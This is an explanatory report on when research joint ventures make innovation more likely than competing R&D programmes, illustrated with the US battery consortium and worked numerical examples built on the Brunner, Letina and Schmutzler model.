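# Research joint ventures and competing research programmes: when cooperation makes innovation more likely

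## What is a research joint venture, and what is it compared with?

A research joint venture is an agreement under which rival firms choose research together, share its cost and all receive the results, while still competing in the product market. The alternative is research competition, in which each firm chooses and pays for its own research and keeps what it finds. Economists have studied which is better for innovation since the 1980s.

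In January 1991 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors agreed to pool technical knowledge and money for research on electric car batteries, according to the National Academies' *Executive Summary* of a later review. They named the partnership the United States Advanced Battery Consortium (USABC). The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the plan under discussion that month was for a battery system that all the members would share.

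Nobody knew which battery chemistry would work. The consortium sent out 130 requests, received 59 proposals based on 16 technologies, and made eight awards covering six of those technologies (National Research Council, *Performance Goals and Project Selection*, 1998). Its best long-term hope was a lithium battery with a solid polymer electrolyte instead of the usual liquid one. It passed over lithium-ion cells with a liquid electrolyte at first and funded them only in January 1995 (National Research Council, *Technical Progress*, 1998). Lithium-ion batteries now power most electric cars. In December 2025 the consortium, now run for Ford, General Motors and Stellantis, invited proposals in nine areas under a nearly $90 million agreement with the US Department of Energy (USABC, 2025).

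The three carmakers could instead have each run a separate battery programme. They might all have backed the same few promising chemistries and paid for the same work three times. Or one of them, hoping to be the only company with a good electric car, might have paid to try a less promising chemistry that the consortium didn't pursue. Which arrangement is more likely to produce a working battery?

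### Three arrangements that look similar

Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler (2024), in *Research Joint Ventures*, describe the version that is easiest to analyse. Two firms combine their research budgets, choose projects to maximise their joint profit and split the cost equally. If the research succeeds, both get the innovation and compete for customers as before. Real ventures come fairly close to this. USCAR, the parent body of the battery consortium, states in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that its purpose is to produce results "which can be independently applied by each member". The carmakers left lead-acid batteries out of their joint research, partly because each was already working on them with its own supplier, in competition with the others, and partly because they doubted that lead-acid could meet the targets.

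In a research cartel, the members coordinate how much each will spend on research, but a member that makes a discovery does not share it. They therefore take into account the harm that one firm's success does to the other when they set their spending, but the agreement does not reduce that harm.

Firms can also do the reverse, promising to share results while each decides alone what to spend. Each firm will receive whatever the other finds, so each has a reason to let the other pay for the research. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that this kind of sharing leads to less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, summarise the earlier result that when firms both share results and plan jointly, prices are lower and profits higher than with sharing alone,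 joint planning alone or no cooperation at all. These findings are a good reason to distinguish the arrangements, but they come from models in which research reliably lowers production costs and only the size of the reduction varies, so they don't show whether cooperation makes research more likely to succeed.

Labels vary between authors. Kamien and his co-authors use "research joint venture" even for sharing without joint planning, and call sharing with joint planning an "RJV cartel". Mukherjee (2023), in *Cooperative R&D for a New Product under Convex Production Costs*, calls the latter "cooperative R&D". In this report, "research joint venture" always means both sharing and joint planning.

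A merger goes further than any of these because it also ends competition in the product market. The merged firm sets prices or output for the whole business, and its gain from an innovation is the increase in a monopolist's profit. Members of a joint venture both have the new technology but still compete with each other for sales. Partly for this reason, competition authorities usually treat joint ventures more leniently than mergers.

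### Four ways to measure success

The battery question was about the innovation probability, meaning the chance that at least one firm finds the innovation. Studies of innovation often use total research spending in its place, on the assumption that more money means a better chance. Brunner and colleagues show that this can go wrong once firms choose between projects. Take a hundred equally promising projects that cost 1 each, exactly one of which will work. Two rivals that both fund the same ten projects spend 20 between them and have a 10% chance of success. A joint venture that funds fifteen different projects spends 15 and has a 15% chance. Spending has fallen by a quarter while the innovation probability has risen by half. (The venture could also fund only eight projects and pocket the rest, in which case both would fall. Nothing in the arithmetic forces it to be ambitious.)

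Speed is another separate measure. If the venture ran its fifteen projects one after another and stopped as soon as one worked, its chance of eventual success would still be 15% and its expected cost would be lower, but the discovery might come years later than if it ran them all at once. The date mattered a great deal to the battery consortium, which wanted a pilot-plant prototype of its first battery in 1994 because California's rules called for zero-emission cars on sale in 1998. A good battery in 2005 would have counted as an eventual success, but it would have come too late for the 1998 requirement.

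Welfare is the benefit to consumers plus firms' profits, minus research costs. It depends on how many firms can use an innovation as well as on whether anyone finds it. Brunner and colleagues point out that a joint venture can slightly reduce the probability of innovation and still leave consumers better off, because both firms can use every discovery it makes. Firms and consumers may also benefit from different arrangements. In Mukherjee's model, where a successful firm can license its discovery to the other, firms prefer to plan research jointly and sell licences afterwards, but consumers and society as a whole may do better if the firms commit to sharing at the start.

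### What an innovation is worth

When the research ends, each of two rival firms either has the innovation or does not, so there are four possible profits per firm. In the notation below, the first symbol after the P is the firm's own position and the second is its rival's, where I means "has the innovation" and 0 means "does not".

- P00: neither firm has it.
- PI0: only this firm has it.
- P0I: only the rival has it.
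- PII: both have it.

The comparison between joint ventures and research competition depends almost entirely on three differences between these numbers. The escape value, PI0 − P00, is a firm's gain from innovating alone and so escaping the competition. The catch-up value, PII − P0I, is its gain from innovating when its rival has also innovated. A firm doing its own research considers the escape value for projects its rival ignores and the catch-up value for projects its rival is also funding. Members of a joint venture always end up level, so the venture instead considers the joint gain, 2 × (PII − P00), which is the two firms' combined gain when both receive the innovation.

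Brunner and colleagues assume that the escape value is larger than the catch-up value, as it is in most standard models of competition. A rival with better technology takes customers and reduces margins, so a firm that innovates after its rival has a smaller business to apply the improvement to.

How fierce the competition is turns out to matter more than anything else about the market. To measure it, imagine a firm that alone has the innovation and then sees its rival get it too. The firm loses PI0 − PII. Competition is soft if this loss is smaller than what each firm gains when both move from the old technology to the new one. It is intense if the loss is larger than what the rival gains by catching up. Anything between the two is moderate. In symbols:

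- Soft: PI0 − PII < PII − P00.
- Moderate: PII − P00 ≤ PI0 − PII ≤ PII − P0I.
- Intense: PI0 − PII > PII − P0I.

Adding PII − P00 to both sides of the first condition shows that competition is soft exactly when the joint gain is larger than the escape value. The last condition is the same as PI0 + P0I > 2PII, so competition is intense exactly when the two firms together earn more with one innovator than with two. In the extreme case, two firms sell identical goods and compete only on price. If they have the same technology, whether old or new, they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. PII and P00 are then both zero, and so is the joint gain.

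### Markets A and B

Two invented markets make the comparison concrete. The arithmetic on them is original and comes from no published study.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| P00 (neither has the innovation) | 4 | 4 |
| PI0 (only this firm has it) | 16 | 11 |
| PII (both have it) | 9 | 9 |
| P0I (only the rival has it) | 1 | 3 |
| Escape value | 12 | 7 |
| Catch-up value | 8 | 6 |
| Joint gain | 10 | 10 |
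| Competition | moderate | soft |

Market A comes from a textbook model, Cournot competition, in which two firms with identical products each choose a quantity and the price adjusts until everything sells. Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each firm have a constant unit cost c. A firm with unit cost x, facing a rival with unit cost y, earns (a − 2x + y)²/(9b). Write s for a − c, the demand net of cost, and suppose that the innovation cuts unit cost by I. With the slope b set at 1/9 the denominator disappears, and the profits are

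- PI0 = (s + 2I)²
- PII = (s + I)²
- P00 = s²
- P0I = (s − I)²

A firm's own cost reduction has a weight of 2 in the formula, and its rival's has a weight of −1. Setting s = 2 and I = 1 gives 16, 9, 4 and 1.

Escaping raises a firm's profit more than catching up does because the firm starts from a higher output. When neither firm has the innovation, each sells 6 units. A firm that innovates alone goes from 6 units to 12, while a firm that catches up goes from 3 to 9. Both add 6 units and raise their margin per unit by the same amount, two thirds, but the firm that escapes earns the increase in margin on more units.

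Competition is never soft in this model, because the joint gain is always 2I² less than the escape value, whatever the size of the market. In Market A, the joint gain is 10 and the escape value is 12. Competition is intense when s is below 1.5 times I, as Brunner and colleagues also find. Market A, with s = 2, has moderate competition but is not far above that threshold.

Soft competition requires products that differ. In Brunner and colleagues' second example, firms set prices, and a number between 0 and 1 measures how readily buyers switch between the two products. If that number is 0.42 and demand net of cost is again twice the cost reduction, the four profits are in almost exactly the proportions 4, 10.9, 9 and 2.9. Market B uses these figures, rounded. The innovation is therefore equally large relative to demand in both markets, but the markets differ in how much one firm's success hurts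 the other. A lone innovator reduces its rival's profit by 3 in Market A and by only 1 in Market B.

Those losses also distinguish a research cartel from a joint venture. In Market A, if one cartel member keeps a discovery to itself, it gains 12 and the other loses 3, so the pair gains 9. If they share the discovery, the pair gains 10. In Market B, the pair gains 6 if one member keeps the discovery and 10 if they share it, so a cartel that doesn't share gives up 4, compared with 1 in Market A.

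Consumers gain more from sharing than the firms do. Consumer surplus is what buyers think their purchases are worth minus what they pay for them. In Market A it is 8 with the old technology, 12.5 if one firm has the innovation and 18 if both do. The innovation therefore adds 4.5 to consumer surplus if one firm keeps it and 10 if both firms share it. On these numbers, consumers would prefer a 10% chance of a shared innovation to a 20% chance of one that a single firm keeps.

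Both markets have the same list of possible research projects, arranged as in the model of Brunner and colleagues. Exactly one project leads to the innovation, and each is equally likely to be the right one. A project's position on the list, t, runs from 0 for the cheapest to nearly 1 for the most expensive. Project t costs C(t) = 10t/(1 − t), so the project a tenth of the way up the list costs about 1.1, the one halfway up costs 10 and the one nine tenths of the way up costs 90. If the firms together fund every project up to t = 0.5, the innovation probability is 0.5. To raise it further, they have to fund increasingly expensive projects.

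### Two opposing forces

Replacing research competition with a joint venture ends duplication, in which two firms pay for the same research project. The savings can be large. USCAR estimates that its joint programme of measuring vehicles' engines and motors in 2025 gave each carmaker about $6 million worth of data for about $1.6 million in cash. The firms may spend the money they save on projects that nobody would otherwise have tried, or they may keep it. But a joint venture also removes the reward for being the only firm to succeed. In Market A, a firm that expects to innovate alone stands to gain 12 before the cost of the project, while a joint venture facing the same cost stands to gain only 10, counting both members' profits. In Market B, the lone firm stands to gain 7 and the venture still 10.

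## How much research do rivals do when each works alone?

To see what a joint venture changes, we need to know which projects the two firms would have funded without it. Letina (2016) worked this out for any number of competing firms in *The road not taken*, and Brunner and colleagues build on the same model.

### The model

The firms choose from the continuous list of projects described earlier, exactly one of which is right. Each firm decides which projects to fund without seeing the other's decision. A firm that funds the right project is certain to get the innovation, even if the other firm funds it too, and a firm that doesn't fund it gets nothing from its research. Because the right project always succeeds, a second team on the same project never raises the chance that somebody succeeds, as it would if the two teams could succeed or fail independently. Brunner and colleagues also give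 each firm a limited budget and make borrowing costly, but in the simpler version here money costs the same wherever it comes from.

Any single project on a continuous list has a negligible chance of being right, so consider a slice holding 1% of the projects. It has a 1% chance of containing the right one and costs 1% of C(t). Around t = 0.5, where C(t) is 10, the slice costs 0.1. A firm that would gain 12 from success can expect 0.12 from this slice and should fund it, but a firm that would gain only 8 can expect 0.08 and should not. Because both the cost and the expected gain are scaled by 1%, the firm can simply compare C(t) with its gain from success. The assumption of equal chances is also less restrictive than it looks, because projects with different chances could be ranked by cost per percentage point of chance and the same comparison would apply.

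### Two cut-offs

A firm without a budget limit can fund one project without giving up another, and only one project can turn out to be right. The firm can therefore consider each project separately, asking what it would gain if that project were right.

That gain is the escape value if the rival is not funding the project and the catch-up value if it is. Since the escape value is the larger of the two, the list divides into three parts:

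- Both firms fund every project that costs less than the catch-up value, because each finds it worthwhile whatever the other does.
- Exactly one firm funds each project that costs between the catch-up value and the escape value. If neither funded it, either could gain by stepping in. If both did, either could gain by dropping out.
- Neither firm funds a project that costs more than the escape value.

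With C(t) = 10t/(1 − t), a project costs less than v when t is below v/(10 + v). The two cut-offs are 8/18 and 12/22 in Market A, and 6/16 and 7/17 in Market B. Funding each project up to t once costs a total of 10 × (−ln(1 − t) − t), where ln is the natural logarithm. The figures for the two markets are original calculations.

| | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms fund projects up to | 0.444 | 0.375 |
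| At least one firm funds projects up to (the innovation probability) | 0.545 | 0.412 |
| Chance that exactly one firm innovates | 0.101 | 0.037 |
| Total research spending | 3.86 | 2.14 |
| Spending on second copies of projects | 1.43 | 0.95 |

More than a third of the spending in Market A, and more than two fifths in Market B, adds nothing to the chance of a discovery. When there is a discovery, both firms make it 81% of the time in Market A and 91% of the time in Market B. Simultaneous discovery is common in real research too. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point to the many cases of independent teams making similar advances, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples". They note that much of the knowledge that research builds on is public, so it isn't surprising that different teams have the same ideas.

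### Many equilibria, one innovation probability

An equilibrium is a pair of research plans that neither firm would want to change, given the other's. There are infinitely many here, because the firms can split the projects in the middle part of the list in any proportion, or one firm can fund them all. Each of these projects is funded in every equilibrium, so the innovation probability is always the same.

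Each firm would prefer to be the one that funds the middle projects. If one firm in Market A funds all of them, it gains about 0.22 after paying for the research, compared with leaving them unfunded, and its rival loses about 0.30 because it may now fall behind. Brunner and colleagues show that even a tiny cost advantage can suggest which firm will fund them. The equilibrium in which the lower-cost firm funds all the middle projects is "risk-dominant", which roughly means that it is the safer choice for firms unsure of each other's plans.

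If the firms can't settle which of them will fund a middle project, each might fund it only with some probability. For neither to prefer a definite choice, that probability has to be (escape value − C(t))/(escape value − catch-up value). Sometimes both firms will then fund a project and sometimes neither will. The innovation probability falls from 0.545 to about 0.515 in Market A, and from 0.412 to about 0.400 in Market B. The figures in the table therefore somewhat favour research competition, since they assume that rivals divide up the middle projects perfectly without talking to each other. Brunner and colleagues consider only equilibria with definite choices, although they report that an earlier version of their model, which allowed partial funding, led to the same economic conclusions.

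### Why a stronger escape motive widens the search

The most expensive project funded is always funded by only one firm, so the innovation probability depends on the escape value but not on the catch-up value. If the catch-up value in Market A rose from 8 to 11 while the escape value stayed at 12, total spending would rise from 3.86 to 4.61, but the innovation probability would stay at 0.545 because all the extra money would go to duplicate projects.

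This is also why the rivals search further in Market A than in Market B, although P00 and PII are the same in both. A lone innovator earns 16 in Market A and only 11 in Market B, so in Market A it is worth paying for less promising projects to become the lone innovator.

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) popularised the idea that firms innovate to escape competition. It extended a 1997 model by Aghion, Harris and Vickers. In the 2005 model, an established firm's incentive to innovate depends on the difference between its profits before and after innovating. Tougher competition can reduce the profit before by more than the profit after, which makes innovation more attractive. Aghion and colleagues called this the "escape-competition effect".

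In their model, two firms sell identical goods and are either level or one step apart in technology. The leader earns a fixed profit and the laggard earns nothing. Level firms each earn a fraction of the leader's profit, from a half if they collude fully to zero if they compete fully on price. If the leader earns 12 and level firms earn 4 each, escaping is worth 8 to a level firm and catching up is worth 4 to a laggard. If competition toughens and level firms earn only 2 each, escaping is worth 10 and catching up is worth 2. With the list of projects used for Markets A and B, the innovation probability would then rise from 0.444 to 0.5, and the duplicated part of the list would shrink from 0.286 to 0.167.

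Letina finds the same pattern when he defines tougher competition as any change that lowers firms' profits. Tougher competition increases variety, meaning the share of projects that at least one firm funds, and reduces duplication. Total spending can rise or fall, depending on which change is larger.

Aghion and his co-authors reach a less one-sided conclusion about competition because they also count it as innovation when a laggard catches up. Tougher competition makes catching up less rewarding, so laggards do less research. Aghion's team calls this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. In the project-choice model, a lower reward for catching up only reduces duplication, since the rival has already found the same thing.

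With both effects at work, Aghion and colleagues predict that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. They found this inverted U in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Since innovation can also affect competition, they checked the result using privatisations, the European single market and interventions by the competition authority, all of which changed competition for reasons other than innovation. The curve was steeper in industries whose firms were technologically close, which is the situation in the models by Letina and by Brunner and colleagues. This is decent support for the escape motive, but patent counts can't show whether firms were trying a wider range of approaches or making more attempts at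 the same ones.

### More firms

In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between the defence contractors Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The merger would have cut the Pentagon's suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems from three to two. According to Letina, officials worried mainly that fewer firms would try fewer approaches. They were less concerned about the amount of research, most of which the Pentagon paid for anyway.

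Letina's model supports them. With several firms, as projects get more expensive, the number of firms funding each one falls in steps, down to one. Reducing the number of firms reduces both variety and duplication, or leaves them unchanged, unless the merger also makes research more efficient. The main model assumes a drastic innovation, one so good that firms without it can't compete, so a lone innovator earns a monopoly profit however many rivals it started with. But firms with fewer rivals earn more before the innovation, so they have less to gain from innovating.

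The result can differ for smaller innovations. Suppose a third identical firm joins Market A, where firms without the innovation stay in business. Each firm then earns 2.25 before the innovation instead of 4. A lone innovator also earns less, about 14.1 instead of 16, because it still shares the market with two others. The escape value falls from 12 to 11.8, and the innovation probability from 0.545 to 0.542. All three firms fund projects up to 0.336, and two of them continue to 0.458, so total spending rises by about a fifth, from 3.86 to 4.66. Letina's result on mergers is therefore most reliable for breakthroughs that would make the existing technology worthless.

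### What would a planner fund?

A planner who chose all the research and gave the results to both firms would never fund a project twice. In Market A, giving both firms the innovation adds 10 to their combined profits and 10 to consumer surplus, so the planner would fund every project costing less than 20. These projects make up two thirds of the list and cost 4.32 in total. If the planner spent only 3.86, as the rivals do, it could still cover 0.643 of the list, compared with the rivals' 0.545, because it would avoid duplication.

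The answer changes if firms keep whatever they find and the planner can't make them share it. A second team on the same project then benefits society, because two firms will compete using the new technology. Letina makes this point and works out the best portfolio under those conditions.

Market A shows how private and social gains differ. When a firm innovates alone, it gains 12, consumers gain 4.5 and the rival loses 3, so society gains 13.5. When a firm catches up, it gains 8, consumers gain 5.5 and the rival loses 7, so society gains only 6.5. This planner would fund projects once up to 0.574 and twice up to 0.394. The rivals stop at 0.545 and 0.444, so they try slightly too few approaches and duplicate slightly too many. Letina proves that, in a large class of markets with identical products, firms always try too few approaches to cutting production costs. He concludes that governments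 should aim research subsidies at costly projects with high potential payoffs.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, seems to find the opposite. In his model of risky research, each firm pays for its chances of making the discovery by various dates, and rivals put in more effort than a planner who counts only the firms' payoffs would want. If consumers are left out in Market A, a lone discovery is worth 12 − 3 = 9, and a planner who couldn't make firms share would stop at 0.474, below the rivals' 0.545. Whether rivals do too much or too little research can therefore depend on whether the planner counts consumers.

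### When catching up is worth more than escaping

All of this depends on the escape value being larger than the catch-up value. In the models behind both Markets A and B, a firm's profit is proportional to the square of an expression that rises by some amount u when the firm innovates and falls by some amount v when its rival does. Multiplying out the squares shows that the escape value exceeds the catch-up value by 2uv, in the same units. In Market A, u is 2 and v is 1, so the gap is 4. The gap is positive whenever a rival's innovation lowers the firm's profit, and it is zero only if buyers never switch between the two products. Brunner and colleagues note that the escape value may not be larger when knowledge spillovers (knowledge that reaches a rival without payment) are strong.

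Strong spillovers can reverse this order by making a rival's success helpful. Suppose each firm's discovery in Market A also cuts its rival's costs by 80% as much as its own, and the cost reductions add up when both firms succeed. A firm's own success now adds 1.2 to the expression that is squared, and its rival's success adds 0.6 instead of subtracting 1. The escape value falls to 6.24, while the catch-up value is 7.68. In this example, the order reverses once the spillover exceeds 50%.

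Each firm then wants to fund a project in the middle of the list, costing between 6.24 and 7.68, only if the other funds it too, so they may both fund it or both ignore it. The model therefore no longer gives a single innovation probability, which could be anywhere from 0.384 to 0.434.

This reversal requires discoveries that build on each other, so that each firm finds something the other's research missed. If there is only a single innovation, which a firm either has or lacks, a leak can only give the rival the same thing. Brunner and colleagues examine that case, with some probability that a lone innovator's discovery leaks to its rival. They find that the escape value never falls below the catch-up value, however likely the leak is.

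## When does a joint venture find the innovation more often than rivals do?

Rivals working separately stop searching at the project whose cost equals the escape value. A joint venture funds every project that costs less than the joint gain, 2 × (PII − P00), which is the increase in the members' combined profit if the venture funds the right project and both get the innovation. It funds each project only once, because a second team would repeat the first team's discovery.

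### The central condition

If the venture funds every project up to position t on the list, its members' expected combined profit is

2P00 + t × (joint gain) − (total cost of the projects up to t).

Searching slightly further adds the joint gain minus C(t) for each unit of t. Since C(t) starts at zero and rises without limit, extra searching is profitable until C(t) equals the joint gain and loses money after that. No other selection of projects does better, because replacing a project with a more expensive one adds cost without changing the chance of success.

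The rivals' upper cut-off is the point where C(t) equals PI0 − P00. Costs rise all the way along the list, so whichever of the two values is larger gives the longer search. The venture has the higher innovation probability exactly when

2 × (PII − P00) > PI0 − P00, or equivalently 2PII > PI0 + P00.

Brunner and colleagues prove this result. The markets that meet the condition are those with soft competition. The result is useful because applying it doesn't require knowing the catch-up value or the cost of research, C(t). The cost affects how far apart the two innovation probabilities are, but not which is higher.

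In Market B, 2PII is 18 and PI0 + P00 is 15, so the venture searches further than the rivals. In Market A, PI0 + P00 is 20, so the venture searches less far than the rivals. The figures here for particular markets are original calculations unless the text names a source.

| | Market A, rivals | Market A, venture | Market B, rivals | Market B, venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds projects costing up to | 12 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
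| Innovation probability | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.412 | 0.500 |
| Chance that both firms get the innovation | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| Total research spending | 3.86 | 1.93 | 2.14 | 1.93 |

The venture makes the same choice in both markets because P00 and PII are the same in both. Only the rivals behave differently.

These figures hold only if the rivals divide the middle projects perfectly. If they don't, their innovation probability in Market A falls to about 0.515, only 1.5 percentage points above the venture's.

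A venture searches further than rivals when sharing a discovery adds more to the pair's profit than a lone discovery would take from the other firm. This condition holds in Market B, where sharing adds 4 and a lone discovery takes 1, but not in Market A, where sharing adds 1 and a lone discovery takes 3.

Brunner and colleagues prove that a venture which raises the innovation probability also raises expected consumer surplus, as long as consumers do best when both firms have the innovation. A venture can also raise expected consumer surplus while making innovation less likely. In Market A, the venture is less likely to succeed than the rivals, but its research is worth 5.00 to consumers on average, compared with 4.90 for the rivals' research, because consumers gain more from a shared innovation.

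### Why the savings do not widen the search

A venture will not necessarily search more widely just because it no longer pays for anything twice. In Market A, ending duplication saves 1.43, and the venture could use that money to cover 64% of the list, as the planner described earlier does.

The members would lose money if the venture spent its savings on more projects. For example, funding the 1% of projects around t = 0.52, where C(t) is about 10.8, would cost 0.108 and raise the members' expected combined profit, before that cost, by only 0.100. The loss would be the same whether or not the venture had saved 1.43 elsewhere. The members therefore keep the savings, and they save another 0.50 by dropping the projects between t = 0.500 and t = 0.545, which one of the rivals would have funded.

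In Market B the venture does fund new projects. It saves 0.95 on duplicates and spends 0.74 on projects between 0.412 and 0.500. It funds these projects because they cost between 7 and 10, which is more than a lone innovator would gain from them but less than the pair would, so it would fund them even if the rivals had never duplicated anything.

All this assumes that firms can raise money for any worthwhile project at the same cost. If borrowing is expensive, firms can use savings to fund projects that would not have been worth a loan.

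### Sharing alone and planning alone

The same method applies to the two partial forms of cooperation. A research cartel, whose members plan together but don't share discoveries, funds no research that costs more than the pair's gain when only one of them makes the discovery, which is 9 in Market A and 6 in Market B. When firms share discoveries but plan separately, each counts only its own gain of PII − P00, which is 5 in both markets.

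| Innovation probability | Market A | Market B |
|---|---|---|
| Research competition | 0.545 | 0.412 |
| Joint planning without sharing | 0.474 | 0.375 |
| Sharing without joint planning | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Research joint venture | 0.500 | 0.500 |

In this model, joint planning without sharing narrows the search whenever a lone discovery harms the rival, because the firms take account of the harm and get nothing extra in return. Sharing without joint planning does even worse in these two markets, since each firm pays the whole cost of a project and receives half the benefit. A venture avoids both problems, so it can beat research competition when neither joint planning nor sharing alone can.

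### Which markets meet the condition?

#### Identical goods

Competition is never soft when two firms sell identical goods and each chooses a quantity, so the venture always has the lower innovation probability. With s for demand net of cost, I for the cost reduction and b for the slope of demand, the two values are

- escape value: (4sI + 4I²)/(9b)
- joint gain: (4sI + 2I²)/(9b)

The joint gain falls short by 2I²/(9b).

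The terms in sI are equal because the expressions that are squared in the profit formula rise by the same total in both cases. A lone innovator's expression rises by 2I, while each firm's rises by I when both innovate. After squaring, the single increase of 2I adds more to profit than the two increases of I combined.

The shortfall is therefore serious only for large innovations. In Market A, where the cost reduction is half of demand net of cost, the joint gain is 17% below the escape value. If the cost reduction were a twentieth instead, the shortfall would be only about 2%.

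A drastic innovation, at the other extreme, gives a lone innovator a monopoly profit. Two firms with identical goods would earn only eight ninths of that profit between them if both had the innovation, so the joint gain is again too small for a joint venture to find it more often than rivals do.

When firms sell identical goods and compete on price, a joint venture does no research. Firms with the same technology compete their profits away, so the joint gain is zero.

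Rivals, by contrast, have a strong reason to search. With Market A's demand and costs, a lone innovator could charge just under its rival's cost and sell 18 units at a margin of 1, for a profit of 18. The innovation probability would be 0.643. The rivals would spend 3.87, almost exactly what they spend in Market A. They would spend none of it on duplicates, because a firm would gain nothing by catching up.

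#### Products that differ

Most firms sell products that buyers don't regard as identical. In the price-competition example that Brunner and colleagues use, the price of a firm's product is 1 minus its own output minus g times its rival's output. The substitution parameter g is 0 if the two products are unrelated and approaches 1 as they become identical. Each firm's profit is proportional to the square of

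(2 − g − g²)(1 − c) + (2 − g²) × (own cost reduction) − g × (rival's cost reduction),

where c is the old unit cost.

If the cost reduction I is small, the change in a square is roughly proportional to the change in the expression inside it. A lone innovator's expression rises by (2 − g²)I. When both firms innovate, each firm's expression rises by (2 − g² − g)I. The joint gain is therefore larger than the escape value when

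2 × (2 − g² − g) > 2 − g².

This simplifies to g² + 2g < 2, or (g + 1)² < 3. The venture is more likely than the rivals to find the innovation when g is below √3 − 1, about 0.73.

The limit is lower for larger innovations, because squaring again favours the lone innovator. It is about 0.66 when the cost reduction is half of demand net of cost, as in Markets A and B, and about 0.6 for the largest breakthroughs. Market B's substitution parameter is 0.42, well below the limit.

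Differences between products also change the result for quantity competition. A firm's own cost reduction then has a weight of 2 and its rival's a weight of −g. For small enough innovations, the condition is 2 × (2 − g) > 2, which holds whenever g is below 1, so any difference between the products is enough. At the innovation size in Markets A and B, g has to be below about 0.85.

There is a rule of thumb behind these results. For a small innovation, a venture widens the search if a firm's own improvement raises its profit by more than twice what the same improvement by its rival would take away. (In these linear models, an improvement that makes every buyer willing to pay I more for a product has the same effect on profit as a cost reduction of I, so the rule covers better products as well as cheaper production.)

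The table compares kinds of market when demand net of cost is twice the cost reduction. A joint venture is more likely than rivals to find the innovation wherever the figure is above 1.

| Market | Joint gain divided by escape value |
|---|---|
| Unrelated products | 2.00 |
| Price competition, g = 0.2 | 1.76 |
| Price competition, g = 0.42 (Market B) | 1.43 |
| Price competition, g = 0.6 | 1.14 |
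| Quantity competition, identical goods (Market A) | 0.83 |
| Price competition, g = 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Price competition, identical goods | 0 |

When the two firms' products are unrelated, a firm loses nothing if the other also innovates, and sharing doubles the benefit of each discovery. As the products become more alike, the joint gain shrinks relative to the escape value.

It would be hard to place a real industry in this table without estimating how readily its customers switch. Carmakers sell differentiated products, which favours a venture like the battery consortium. But if only one carmaker had a cheap, long-range electric car, it might take a great many customers from the others, and then the escape value would be large too.

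### More than two firms

Brunner and colleagues show that the same comparison applies when three firms form a single venture. The rivals' probability of innovating still depends on what a lone innovator gains, while the venture now counts the gains of all three members. With a symbol added for the third firm, the venture searches further than the rivals do when 3PIII > PI00 + 2P000.

A third member makes the difference between the two arrangements larger in both example markets:

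- **Market A with a third identical firm.** The escape value is 11.8 and the joint gain is 8.4. The innovation probability is 0.542 with rivals and 0.458 with a venture.
- **Market B with a third, equally different product.** The escape value is about 6.3 and the joint gain about 10.3. The innovation probability is 0.386 with rivals and 0.506 with a venture.

With identical goods and quantity competition, the joint gain of a venture that includes all n firms is less than the escape value by n(n − 1)I²/((n + 1)²b), however many firms there are. With differentiated products and price competition, the limit on g for small innovations falls from 0.73 with two firms to about 0.71 with three.

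The result can be very different if the venture leaves out some competitors, as real ventures often do. In one example from Brunner and colleagues, Renault, Nissan and Mitsubishi agreed to invest $26 billion in common platforms for electric vehicles. They compete with many other carmakers.

Brunner and colleagues study four firms that form two rival ventures with two members each. Both ventures fund the cheap projects, so some duplication remains, and only one venture funds each of the dearer ones. The ventures together have a higher innovation probability than four separate firms when

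2 × (PII00 − P0000) > PI000 − P0000.

The first two symbols after the P on the left stand for the firm and its partner, and the last two for the members of the other venture. The partners must share a discovery with each other, but they can still get ahead of the other two firms.

This condition is much easier to meet. For example, suppose four firms with Market A's demand and costs sell identical goods and choose quantities. Each earns 1.44 if no firm innovates, 12.96 if it alone innovates, 9 if it and one other firm innovate, and 3.24 if all four do. A lone innovator therefore gains 11.52, while two partners who innovate together gain a combined 15.12.

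| Arrangement | Innovation probability | Total research spending |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate firms | 0.535 | 5.00 |
| Two ventures of two firms | 0.602 | 4.26 |
| One venture of four firms | 0.419 | 1.24 |

Four firms find the innovation more often, and spend less, when they form two rival ventures than when they work separately. A single venture of all four finds it least often, because no member can get ahead of the others.

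This result does not depend on the particular numbers. With four firms, identical goods and quantity competition, the partners' joint gain exceeds the lone innovator's by (4sI + 2I²)/(25b), as long as s is at least twice I. Two competing ventures therefore widen the search in this kind of market, even though a venture between the only two firms in a market always narrows it. For an authority judging a proposed venture, whether the members have serious competitors outside it may matter more than how fiercely they compete with each other.

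### What the model assumes

The firms in the model are identical. If they differed, the firm with the larger escape value would determine how far the rivals search, because it would fund projects that the other ignores. Suppose the escape values in Market B were 10.5 and 3.5 instead of 7 each, and the joint gain were still 10. The rivals would then search slightly further than the venture, even though the average escape value would be the same. So when one firm gains much more than the other from getting ahead, a venture between them is less likely to widen the search than the averages suggest.

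The assumption that exactly one project is right, and that it always works, has a larger effect. It is the reason the condition does not depend on research costs. When a firm considers a project that its rival is not funding, it knows that the rival will not have the innovation if that project is the right one. If several projects could work, the rival might have succeeded with another, and the firm would have to consider both the case where the rival succeeds and the case where it fails.

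Moraga-González and Motchenkova (2026), in *Mergers and R&D Investment*, analyse this problem for mergers, where the partners also set prices together. A merger's effect on research is a weighted average of its effects when the partner succeeds and when it fails. The weights depend on how quickly research costs rise. In some of the markets they examine, a merger increases research only if the firms were unlikely to succeed beforehand, and in others only if they were likely to. In these markets, profits alone are therefore not enough to predict whether a merger will increase or reduce research.

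Projects may also lead to innovations of different value. Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar, in *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, find that a merger can shift research from one kind of project to another, a change that a single innovation probability can't capture. Consumers benefit if firms keep a larger share of the social benefit from the more profitable project than from the other.

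Finally, the model assumes that members keep competing for customers as hard as before. Brunner and colleagues call this assumption debatable and cite evidence that some research ventures have encouraged collusion. The model also leaves out the costs of setting up and governing a venture.

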